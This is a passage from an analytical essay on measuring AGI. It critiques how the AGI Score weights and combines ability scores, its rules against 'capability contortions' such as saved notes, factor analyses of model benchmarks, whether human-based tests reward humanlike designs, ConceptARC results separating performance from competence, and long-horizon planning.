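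Other reasonable weights would change the result more. Doubling the weight of knowledge, literacy and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score to 66%, while doubling the weight of the other seven abilities would lower it to 50%. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that other weightings could be reasonable. The paper's total score is still useful for comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4, because GPT-5 scored at least as high on every ability, so its total would be at least as high under any weights.

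### Adding the scores or multiplying them

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total "could be misleading". A system might score 90% with zero on memory storage, and this form of amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole ability profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. But their total is a sum, so losing ten points on memory lowers it by the same amount as losing ten points anywhere else.

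A geometric mean comes closer to the analogy. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten ability scores. Suppose one system scores 50% on every ability, while another scores 100% on five and zero on the rest. The ordinary average is 50% for both, but the geometric mean is 50% for the first and zero for the second.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for memory storage, so both have a geometric mean of zero, which doesn't show any of the progress between them. The geometric mean can also rise too sharply when a single score improves. If GPT-5 had scored 30% for memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would have risen from zero to about 54%.

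Failing at planning also barely lowers the geometric mean, because planning is scored as part of reasoning before the ten abilities are combined. A system that fails only the planning tests gets 90% for reasoning and 100% for everything else, so its geometric mean is about 99%.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) proposed a compromise based on a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. He raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more heavily. He calculates this for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the ordinary average. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. These figures use an earlier version of the profile, in which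 GPT-5's total was 58%.

These figures depend partly on what replaces a score of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Replacing the zero with 1% would have given about 39%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to choose between those replacements, so the 24% is much less exact than it looks.

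As support, Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to its 6% on a different reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence because percentages on unrelated tests have no common scale. There is no reason to expect a good measure of general intelligence to produce the same number as a set of puzzles.

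A more basic objection is that people's abilities can be very uneven too. Someone blind from birth would score zero for visual processing, so the geometric mean would put their general intelligence at zero. The sum would deduct at least 14 points, ten for visual processing and four for visual working memory. Neither result is a sensible measure of a blind person's intelligence, but the zero is far worse. Fourati is right that some weaknesses are crippling, but which ones depends on what the person or machine is trying to do.

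In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) makes a similar point about adding scores. Putting two scores on a scale from 0 to 100 does not make a five-point gain on one equal to a five-point gain on the other. Whether a strength can offset a weakness also depends on how someone will use the result. A company that needs a system to remember its clients from week to week gains nothing if the system gets better at calculus, but someone tracking broad progress over several years might reasonably be satisfied with the sum.

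### Capability contortions

The score also depends on what a system may use during the test. *A Definition of AGI* introduces the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that use a strength to make up for a weakness. One is a long context window, which lets a model take in a lot of text at once. A user can paste in all their earlier conversations, and the model will seem to remember them. Another is searching the internet or a database for facts that the model would otherwise get wrong.

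Hendrycks and colleagues object that these workarounds hide what is missing. Rereading everything is slow and takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Search retrieves facts but does not give a model a memory of its own experience. They therefore test memory storage in a new session with no external tools. To earn the points for not making things up, a model must invent answers to fewer than 5% of a set of factual questions, again without searching. Search is allowed for the one point on current affairs.

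Krakauer considers it a mistake to test a tool-using model without its tools. He compares it to measuring the intelligence of literate people while forbidding them to write, and notes that much of what is distinctive about human thought depends on writing, mathematics and institutions. But a psychologist who wants to know how many digits someone can remember doesn't let them write the digits down. The result is informative as long as nobody mistakes it for a measure of what the person can do with pencil and paper.

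It is harder to decide what counts as outside storage for a machine than for a person. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training. A system that instead saved notes in text files could answer the same questions just as well after 48 hours and still score zero, because the test forbids outside storage. This conflicts with the first principle in Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues, that a definition should be based on what a system can do, not how it does it.

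Step-by-step reasoning raises the same problem. Many models solve hard problems more reliably if they write out their working before answering. This uses a strength in writing to offset a weakness in reasoning, which fits the description of a capability contortion. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which the system decides whether to reason at length, and counted its answers toward the score. A critic can fairly ask why a model may use notes it writes while answering a question but not notes it saved the day before.

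*A Definition of AGI* does not answer this objection directly. Its supporters could reply that written reasoning brings in no outside information, so the answer still comes from the model. That argument would justify banning search, but not the model's own notes. They could also reply that slow reasoning already lowers a model's score for speed.

The second reply also suggests a better rule for memory. Testers could let a system keep its own notes, then report how much time and money it spends using them. They could also lengthen the delay from two days to several weeks to see whether the workaround breaks down, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. If the workaround held up, there would be little reason to call it an illusion.

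### Whether machines have the same abilities as people

In people, a few scores can predict many others. Whether this is also true of machines depends on how their scores are related to one another.

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. All the tests correlated positively, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, more than is typical in people. They also looked for four narrower factors beneath it but, as Reynolds notes, could not interpret them. They concluded that the scores were better described as achievement, meaning what the models had learned, than as intelligence.

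Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive and averaged 0.82. Nineteen models had complete results on a core set of five benchmarks, and one general factor accounted for 90% of the variation among them. Part of this was because later models tend to be better at everything, but the factor still accounted for 77% after he removed the trend over time.

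Machines therefore appear to have a stronger general factor than people, but this does not make them more generally intelligent. A factor describes how systems differ from one another, not how evenly each one's abilities are developed. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. If every model does, memory storage does not vary between models and has no effect on the factor, which could be very strong even though none of them can store new memories.

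The factor may also have a different cause in machines. Developers train their models on much of the same text and try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks, so scores can rise together without any single underlying ability. Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that mental tests correlate because each draws on many small processes and any two tests share some of them.

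The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the decline he found in the general factor when he compared shorter periods using four benchmarks. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after that. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialization, as some developers began to build models that reason at length. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

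Saturation could also explain at least some of the decline. Once nearly every model gets nearly every arithmetic problem right, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and noise on one benchmark does not correlate with noise on another. Researchers would need harder tests and many more models to distinguish the effect of saturation from real specialization.

Krakauer then subtracted the general factor from the 19 models' scores. In what remained, competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with programming (0.53). Under CHC theory, the two mathematics benchmarks should correlate positively, but they correlated negatively. This hints that machine abilities do not divide up as human ones do.

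Most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, which is about what subtracting the general factor would produce whatever the models are like. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to that factor, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average, and each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. Five sets of numbers with this property and a similar spread have an average correlation of −0.25. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as evidence that models improve at one skill at the expense of another. The particular pairings may still mean something, but the negative average is not evidence of such a trade-off.

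Psychologists have a more systematic way to check such groupings. Two tests of the same ability should agree closely (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less closely (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this check to 56 AI benchmarks. Krakauer's data suggest why it is needed. School arithmetic and programming scores correlated at 0.90 after he removed the trend over time, so those two benchmarks hardly distinguish between the skills they are supposed to measure.

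AI tests often have problems with construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing and found weak links between benchmark tasks and the abilities their designers wanted to measure. It also provides a checklist for building new benchmarks.

*A Definition of AGI* avoids some of these weaknesses. It tells testers to reword questions and try similar ones, in case a developer has trained the model on the answers, and it usually treats a good score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient. But it scores only two models, which is too few for a factor analysis. Testers would have to run the whole set of tests on dozens of systems to get any evidence about whether its ten abilities are separate in machines.

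The weights matter more for machines than for people. We would expect a person who could not plan at all to do badly on many other tests, so giving planning only one point would make little difference. A machine might fail at planning but do well enough at everything else to score 99%. This is a serious possibility only because machine abilities may be less closely correlated than human abilities usually are.

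The list of human abilities can be useful even if mach­ine abilities turn out to be structured differently. Reynolds notes that CHC theory can guide what a set of tests covers, so that testers do not examine only one familiar kind of task. Predicting how a system will behave outside the tests requires more evidence. He cites 2026 work by Jung and colleagues, who ranked language models by their scores on psychological tests designed for people, and then by their behaviour on matching tasks. The rankings did not agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Those two tests concern attitudes rather than ability, but they show that a fairly reliable test can still rank machines in the wrong order.

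### Google DeepMind's alternative profile

Google DeepMind's framework, published in March 2026, uses a different list of ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues based the list on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, not only on correlations between test scores. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

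Google DeepMind's list of faculties differs greatly from the AGI Score. Planning gets only one point in a hundred in the AGI Score, but in Google DeepMind's list it is one of three main parts of executive functions, along with resisting impulses and switching flexibly between tasks. Social cognition is a whole faculty in that list, while the AGI Score gives two points to understanding other minds. Speed is worth ten points in the AGI Score but is not a separate faculty for Google DeepMind. Both lists come from research on human minds, so that research evidently allows more than one profile.

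Google DeepMind reports a separate percentile for each faculty, so nobody has to decide how much memory should count relative to reasoning. Testers must still decide how much each task counts within a faculty.

Google announced the framework alongside a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, in which researchers would build the tests the framework still lacked.

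## Does matching humans reward copying human cognition?

The AGI Score and Google DeepMind's ten faculties both take their lists of abilities from research on people. Critics object that a standard of this kind rewards machines for copying human cognition, including parts of it that a machine may not need. The charge can mean three different things:

- Coverage: the tests count only abilities that people have, so a machine gets no credit for any others.
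- Steering: developers who aim for the human level build humanlike systems and neglect designs that might work better.
- Process: a machine must think the way people do, as well as achieve what they achieve.

Critics can object that people chose the subject of a chemistry exam, but not that the exam rewards thinking like a human, because the examiner accepts a correct answer however the machine reached it. Reading the questions can't show whether the exam steers developers, because that depends on how developers respond to it.

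The argument that matching humans rewards copying human cognition has three premises: human ability is specialised, tests designed around people therefore give credit for traits of little general value, and developers build systems to have the traits the tests measure.

### How specialised human ability is

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists. They begin with Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Computers do complex mathematics, but in 2024 most robots still struggled to fold laundry or turn a doorknob, according to Scientific American. Goldfeder and colleagues explain this by evolution. Walking and seeing feel easy to us and chess feels hard because our ancestors needed to walk and see to survive, but nobody needed to play chess.

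If so, how much effort a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. People who write human-expert benchmarks look for questions that humans find hard, and some of those will be easy for a computer.

Goldfeder and colleagues next discuss Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary chess programs beat him easily and are no longer particularly hard to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it. The example shows that the best human performance can be far below what is possible, but it doesn't show that the range of human abilities is narrow. Carlsen can also cook a meal and hold a conversation, and the chess program can do neither.

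They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, it states that no learning or search method beats any other when their results are averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. One learner always predicts that the second digit will repeat, and another always predicts that it will change. After 00, the first learner is right if the string is 000, and the second is right if it is 001. After 01, 10 and 11, each learner is again right for one of the two possible strings. Each is therefore right for exactly four of the eight strings, and so is any other learner. If most strings in the real world were 000 or 111, the first learner would do much better, but only because its assumption happened to suit that world.

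The theorem rules out a learner that is best at everything. It implies much less about people, because it gives every possible problem equal weight, and almost none of those problems have a pattern to learn. The theorem allows for a learner that does well wherever there is a simple pattern, and such a learner would be general in a useful sense.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it spread that energy over infinitely many. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but learning one skill can help with many tasks, as learning to read helps with law, chemistry and cooking. They acknowledge that training on related tasks can help, but point out that tasks can also compete for a model's capacity and make it worse at each.

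The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American about a similar tension in people. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but the rapid changes in their minds make them poor long-term planners. She concluded that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

This became a public argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast and said the term really refers to human-level intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported. LeCun later co-wrote the paper with Goldfeder.

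Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two argued that the human brain is general in the same way as an idealized computer, in that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

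This is partly right, since a person with a pencil and plenty of paper can follow any computer program one step at a time. But an ordinary computer gets through a billion steps in about a second, and a person doing one step per second would need 32 years without a break. Goldfeder and colleagues argue along these lines that even if brains are general under ideal conditions, which they doubt, real people have finite time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

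Neither argument gives a useful standard for generality. A cheap laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, so generality in principle does not distinguish a person from a laptop. Hassabis could reply that people learn and an empty laptop does not, but nobody has shown that a person could learn every computable skill, even with unlimited time. The rejoinder sets a standard that nothing can meet, which makes the word "general" useless. With only ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 2<sup>1024</sup> different rules for turning them into a yes-or-no answer, a number with 309 digits, and no brain or computer could learn more than a tiny fraction of those rules.

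Generality is more useful when treated as a matter of degree. People are specialised relative to the range of possible minds, but much less specialised than a chess program. This supports a modest version of the first premise, that the human range is one among many, but not the stronger claim that it is too narrow to be worth matching.

The two men disagreed more about the word than about machines. At the World Economic Forum in Davos the following month, both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026), and Hassabis said the systems of the time were "nowhere near" it. They spoke almost eight months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

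### Reaction times, rhythm and memory without notes

*A Definition of AGI* is a convenient place to look for traits of little general value.

Reaction time is worth two points. In one test, the system must say "hello" immediately after reading the instruction, and in another it must name the colour of an image as fast as it can. Quick reactions are valuable in a machine that drives a car but almost worthless in one that spends hours designing a drug. Psychologists have a reason to test reaction time in people, because those who react quickly also tend to do somewhat better on other mental tests. But quick reactions aren't evidence of intelligence in a machine, since even a simple electronic switch reacts faster than any person.

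A system earns one point for rhythm if it can recognize, repeat and keep time with a beat. These skills have little use outside music and dancing.

These three points barely affect the total, but Hendrycks and colleagues write that a score of 100% signifies AGI. Taken literally, this means a system that could do everything else on the list would not be AGI if it couldn't keep a beat, though nobody would say a person lacks general intelligence for that reason.

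Long-term memory, by contrast, has general value, since anyone who remembers last month's work will do this month's better. But the need to keep memories inside the head may be peculiar to people, who cannot search a library of their own notes in a fraction of a second. A machine that can might get most of the benefit without the human mechanism. A test that bans saved notes therefore measures a valuable ability but gives credit for only one way of having it.

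The list also creates bias through what it leaves out. Goldfeder and colleagues give echolocation, which some animals use to find their way, as an example of something people cannot do well. A machine that mastered it would gain no points. A machine would also gain nothing by going far beyond the human level at something on the list, because each ability is capped at ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that current systems are narrower than well-educated people but "far smarter on some specific tasks". The low scores reflect that narrowness, but the cap hides how far the systems exceed people on those tasks.

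Defenders of human-based tests can reply that most of these tests score results rather than processes, as the first principle of Levels of AGI recommends. This is a good answer to the charge that the tests reward copying human cognition, and it applies to nearly every exam-style benchmark. It does not answer the charge that the tests leave out some abilities, because people still decide which results count.

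This reply only partly defends the AGI Score, which doesn't count some workarounds that succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a test has to start with humans because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. Gopnik would dispute that premise, but most definitions of AGI assume it.

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, accept that research has to start with human abilities but deny that a machine must have the human version of them. A researcher who wants to know whether a machine can reason begins by looking for something like human reasoning, but should be willing to find a different kind. On this view, rhythm is a reasonable thing to test, but failing at it should count against a machine's general intelligence only if other abilities turn out to depend on it.

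### Whether developers build what the tests measure

The third premise is causal and has the least direct evidence. Its best-known version comes from the economist Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*. He argued that thousands of researchers and entrepreneurs have aimed to match human intelligence ever since Turing proposed his imitation game. Machines that do what people do can replace them, so workers lose bargaining power, while machines that do what people cannot do create new products and services and leave workers able to demand a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson thought that engineers, executives and policymakers all had too much incentive to favor machines that replace workers.

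The Turing Trap warns more about economics than about the design of minds. Brynjolfsson used "human-like" to mean able to substitute for human labour, which a machine could do without thinking at all like a person. He also blamed incentives in general, and tests are only one part of those. He evidently did not regard every human benchmark as a trap, because in 2025 he co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which says that it does not measure economic value.

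*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) analyses hundreds of thousands of research articles and finds that humanlike terms for language models are common and becoming more so. It identifies five assumptions behind this vocabulary, including that models must reason in natural language and that researchers should evaluate them on benchmarks originally meant for people. For each assumption, it presents an alternative that works but few researchers have explored.

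This evidence comes closest to directly supporting the claim that human benchmarks steer researchers toward human-like designs, but it is suggestive at best. It shows that researchers often describe models in human terms and have neglected some alternatives. They might have neglected those alternatives even without the benchmarks, for example because models learn from human text and so reason most easily in natural language. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare similar research groups with different targets, or show that designs changed after a particular benchmark became popular.

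Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, describe how a measure can become entrenched. Once organizations arrange their work around a standard, such as a grade of grain or a university ranking, people take the standard for granted and begin changing the thing it measures to fit it. They cite earlier work that found similar effects in machine-learning benchmarks. This makes it plausible that AI benchmarks direct effort towards the tasks they contain, but it does not follow that they make systems' internal processes more like human cognition.

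The history of the ARC puzzles suggests that a program can outscore its rivals on a test designed around human cognition without copying that cognition. François Chollet designed the puzzles in 2019 around knowledge that he considered close to innate in people, such as the idea of an object. In 2024 a competition offered $600,000 to any program that got more than 85% of a private set right. The best entry scored about 54%, using a method unlike the way people solve the puzzles. It started with a language model, trained it further on puzzles and altered versions of them, and then trained it again during the test itself.

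The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that building humanlike processes into AI satisfies researchers but usually works less well than general methods that use more computing power. If he is right, a developer who only wants a high score has an incentive not to copy human cognition. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise point to systems that surpass people by playing against themselves, with no human examples to imitate.

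The evidence suggests that popular tests influence which tasks developers work on, but there is little evidence that they push developers towards building systems that do those tasks the way humans do.

### A capable mind that fails

In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, one member of a species called the tines is about as intelligent as a wolf. Four or five together exchange thoughts by high-pitched sound and form a single person as intelligent as a human. The tines are baffled that humans call just one body a person.

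TineAI is a thought experiment about an AI system made of four separable parts, which are each stupid alone but reason like a person together. It is meant to show that a system could fit any sensible definition of AGI and still fail the AGI Score, because the tests are built on the assumption that a mind is a single unit.

That conclusion doesn't yet follow, because a tester who gave every question to the whole system would mark only its answers, and it could pass. It would fail only if the tester treated one of the parts as an outside tool and switched it off. Suppose one part stores the day's events and sends them to the other three on request. If an engineer puts all four on one computer and calls the storage part a memory module, the system might earn all ten points for memory storage. If the storage part runs on a separate computer and the tester calls it a database, the system could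 score zero, even though the whole system gives the same answers.

The boundary is already unclear in real systems. Many large models send each query to a few specialised groups of their parameters, and nobody counts those groups as outside help. The thought experiment therefore exposes a gap in the rules, because a score should not depend on what an engineer calls a component.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption that intelligence belongs to individuals. They contrast this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that firms, academic communities and even humanity as a whole can have collective intelligence. Tests of human intelligence compare one person with another, and AI benchmarks have mostly followed this approach by testing one model at a time. The AGI Society was right that what several systems do together is not evidence about any one of them, but it can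 be excellent evidence about the group.

### A machine that passes by an unintended route

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute looked for the opposite error, in which a machine gets the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used ConceptARC, a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

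ConceptARC has ten puzzles for each of 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside or above and below. Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480 tasks. The researchers gave them to three models, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes as images and sometimes as tables of numbers from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. Each model had one attempt at each task, and had to produce the finished grid and state the rule in words.

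The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle is about. An unintended rule fits the examples but misses the concept, and a wrong rule does not fit the examples. The results below are for models that could also write and run Python code.

| Model | Correct grids, from numbers | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, from images | Intended rules, from images |
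|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

In an earlier study, people who were given the same tasks as images got 73% right. They gave an unintended or wrong rule for only about 7% of their correct answers. By accuracy alone, o3 had passed the human level, and it scored slightly higher without Python, at 77.1%.

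In one puzzle, the right answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's unintended rule was to find the numbers that occur least often and pick the second smallest. This gave the correct answer only because of the numbers that happened to stand for the colours. If the researchers had numbered the colours differently, the puzzle would have looked the same to a person, but Claude's rule could have failed.

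o3's score falls from 75.6% to about 55% when only correct answers that came with an intended rule are counted. The human score is less certain, because about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. People would score about 68% if all of those rules were intended and about 54% if none were. The evidence therefore favours people, but their lead could be as large as about 13 points or nonexistent.

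Another weakness of the comparison is that people saw images, while the models that did well saw numbers. People might also take numerical shortcuts if they saw only numbers. Beger and colleagues reply that others had inferred from scores on the numerical version that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that they set out to test this inference. That is fair, but it means that comparing the 27% with the 7% is partly a comparison of two formats. Sorting the rules also takes judgement, and in a check on 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time.

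A stated rule might also not be how the model found its answer. The researchers checked this by comparing the rules with the grids, and they matched in more than 90% of the cases examined.

They also counted words and found that human rules more often referred to objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often referred to cells, rows and values. This is weaker evidence of shallow reasoning, because a rule about cells can be just as general as one about shapes. When o3 described the middle colour as the middle element of a list, the researchers rightly accepted that as an intended rule.

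With images, accuracy on the benchmark understated what the models had understood, though it had overstated this in the other format. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, in Gemini's case about four times as often. Among other problems, they had trouble reading the grid's size from the picture.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built a program that generates puzzles of this type and used it to make 1,600 new ones, 100 for each concept. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, which makes it possible to test whether a model's rule generalizes, because a rule that works by luck is much less likely to solve all ten. They tested models whose parameters anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right and solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but it solved all ten in only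 23%. If it had understood every rule either perfectly or not at all, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of the puzzles.

Flawed puzzles probably do not explain the failures. At least one model solved all ten grids for 69% of the puzzles, and the researchers had checked every puzzle by hand. The study has no human baseline, though, and even people who understand a rule make mistakes applying it. Someone who knew every rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. The results also do not cover the strongest models of late 2026, which cannot be downloaded.

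Mondorf and colleagues then looked inside Qwen3.5-27B to see which puzzles it represented similarly. In 73% of comparisons at the layer where the pattern was clearest, two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, were closer together than two that did not. The figure was 65% for puzzles that shared one of the benchmark's concepts, and chance would give 50%. The model had apparently formed abstractions, but they matched the operations better than the human designers' categories. The researchers have not shown that the model uses these groupings to solve the puzzles.

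They also trained a tiny network, with about 18 million parameters, only on these puzzles. With 24 examples of each puzzle, it got 77% of the test grids right and solved all ten grids in 58% of the puzzles. It did better than any of the language models, which had seen only three examples of each puzzle, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. A high score can come from general reasoning or from a lot of practice at the puzzles, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

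### When a failure shows a missing ability

These results depend on a distinction between performance, which is how well a system does on a task, and competence, which Millière and Rathkopf define as its capacity to meet the standard under ideal conditions. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily suspect machines of succeeding without competence but rarely consider that a competent machine might fail.

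They describe two ways this goes wrong. One is to assume that a failure always shows that the ability is missing, when something else may have interfered. The other is to assume that a machine that succeeds by a different method from ours does not really have the ability, when what matters is whether the method works on new cases. A machine that had learned a general method for adding would understand addition even if no person adds that way, whereas one that had memorized a huge table of sums would not, because it could not do a new sum.

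By that standard, Claude's rule about the second smallest number is poor because it depends on an arbitrary code, not because a person wouldn't have thought of it. Qwen3.5-27B's grouping of puzzles by operation is different from a human's but not worse.

Several things can hide an ability that a machine has, including a test that also requires some other ability. To find out whether a model knows grammar, a researcher can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results, because the question also tests whether the model can talk about grammar.

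People and models may also be tested under unequal conditions. One study found that people were better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

Sometimes a model gets an answer wrong because it does too little computation. One experimental model was given a sentence about someone who made lamps from glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of internal computation, its answer was the jars, but after more rounds it correctly chose the glow sticks. In other cases, one mechanism interferes with another. A small network can learn a general method of arithmetic and still give wrong answers because it has not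 yet lost the answers it memorized earlier.

This defence is risky because an admirer of a machine can always blame its failures on something else. Researchers can guard against this by naming the obstacle and then removing it, and a dispute about analogies shows how this could work. Language models did well on puzzles about letter sequences, but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that their performance fell when the puzzles used a reordered alphabet. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool. If a model still fails after it gets a tool for counting, trouble with counting can't explain the failure.

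One wrong answer under one set of conditions is weak evidence that a machine lacks an ability. Failure becomes good evidence when the machine had the same instructions and practice as the people, had enough computing power, and kept failing after the tester removed every specific obstacle anyone had proposed.

Comparisons between people and machines should count people's mistakes too. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, the habit of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. A researcher who expects near-perfect grammar from a machine but dismisses people's mistakes as slips is comparing the machine with an idealized person. On ConceptARC, people got 27% of the tasks wrong, although the designers had meant them to be easy.

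Hidden competence is important for deciding what a machine is and for predicting what a better harness might get out of it. But a buyer who just wants the work done should judge the whole system as it will run, because a model that understands a picture and still draws the wrong grid hasn't done the work.

### Which versions of the charge hold up

The criticism about coverage holds against every definition limited to human abilities, but its seriousness depends on what the test is meant to measure. A test meant only to compare machines with people can fairly leave out echolocation. If the test is meant to measure general intelligence, its developers need to justify excluding useful abilities that people lack and requiring ones like rhythm that seem to matter little outside music. They could deal with much of this criticism by reporting such traits separately instead of making them conditions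 of AGI.

Levels of AGI and most exam-style benchmarks don't reward copying human cognition. The AGI Score partly does, because it bans saved notes. For most benchmarks, a more pressing worry is that they test so little of how a machine reaches its answers that it can pass through heavy practice or by relying on an arbitrary code, such as the numbers that stand for colours in a puzzle. Testers can catch much of this without requiring machines to think like people, for example by renumbering the colours.

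The claim that human-expert benchmarks steer AI development remains plausible but unproven. There is reason to think that developers work on the tasks in popular tests, which could leave useful abilities unlike those of humans undeveloped. The stronger claim, that pursuing human scores leads developers to build humanlike minds, is hard to reconcile with the methods that have succeeded.

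## Long-horizon planning and the length of tasks

The AGI Score gives planning one point out of 100, and most expert exams do not test it. But a lot of valuable work, such as running a clinical trial or keeping a company solvent, depends on planning.

Long-horizon planning has no standard definition. A workable one is choosing what to do now to get results much later, and revising the plan as results come in. It is hardest when early choices limit later ones and when mistakes take a long time to show. The length of the horizon depends on the number of linked decisions and the delay before feedback rather than the hours worked, so a five-minute chess game can require more planning than a night watchman's eight-hour shift.

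A task may take a long time without needing any planning. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. METR treats long inputs the same way. Searching ten million words for one fact would take a person weeks, but many readers could split the text between them.

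Memory and reliability are also different from planning. A planner can remember everything it has already tried and still not know what to do next. A clerk who copies 10,000 invoices without an error is extremely reliable but needs no foresight. Since a long plan usually requires memory and reliability too, we can't tell from a machine's failure to carry one out which ability it lacked.

METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems. Those problems make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried, so the work is hard to divide among several people.

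### A travel puzzle and a shop

The three-city travel puzzle in the AGI Score's planning test has only six possible orders for the cities. The question contains all the facts, and nothing changes while the solver thinks. Solving it is a kind of planning, but the solver never has to carry out the plan and so never finds out if it was wrong.

Someone who runs a shop for six months doesn't know at first which products will sell, and can find out only by stocking them. If the cheapest supplier takes three weeks to deliver, the owner must order before knowing what customers will want. Each order also leaves less money for the next. If the shop runs out of cold drinks in July, the owner usually made the mistake in June. The owner has to notice the problem, trace it to the decision that caused it and change how the shop orders.

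An examiner could try to test long-horizon planning with short questions, for example by describing a shop on day 90 and asking what to order. The answer would reveal something about the machine's judgement, but the examiner would have chosen the shop's condition. In a real run, that condition would result from the machine's own decisions over the previous 89 days. A machine that gives good advice about a well-run shop may still run its own shop badly.

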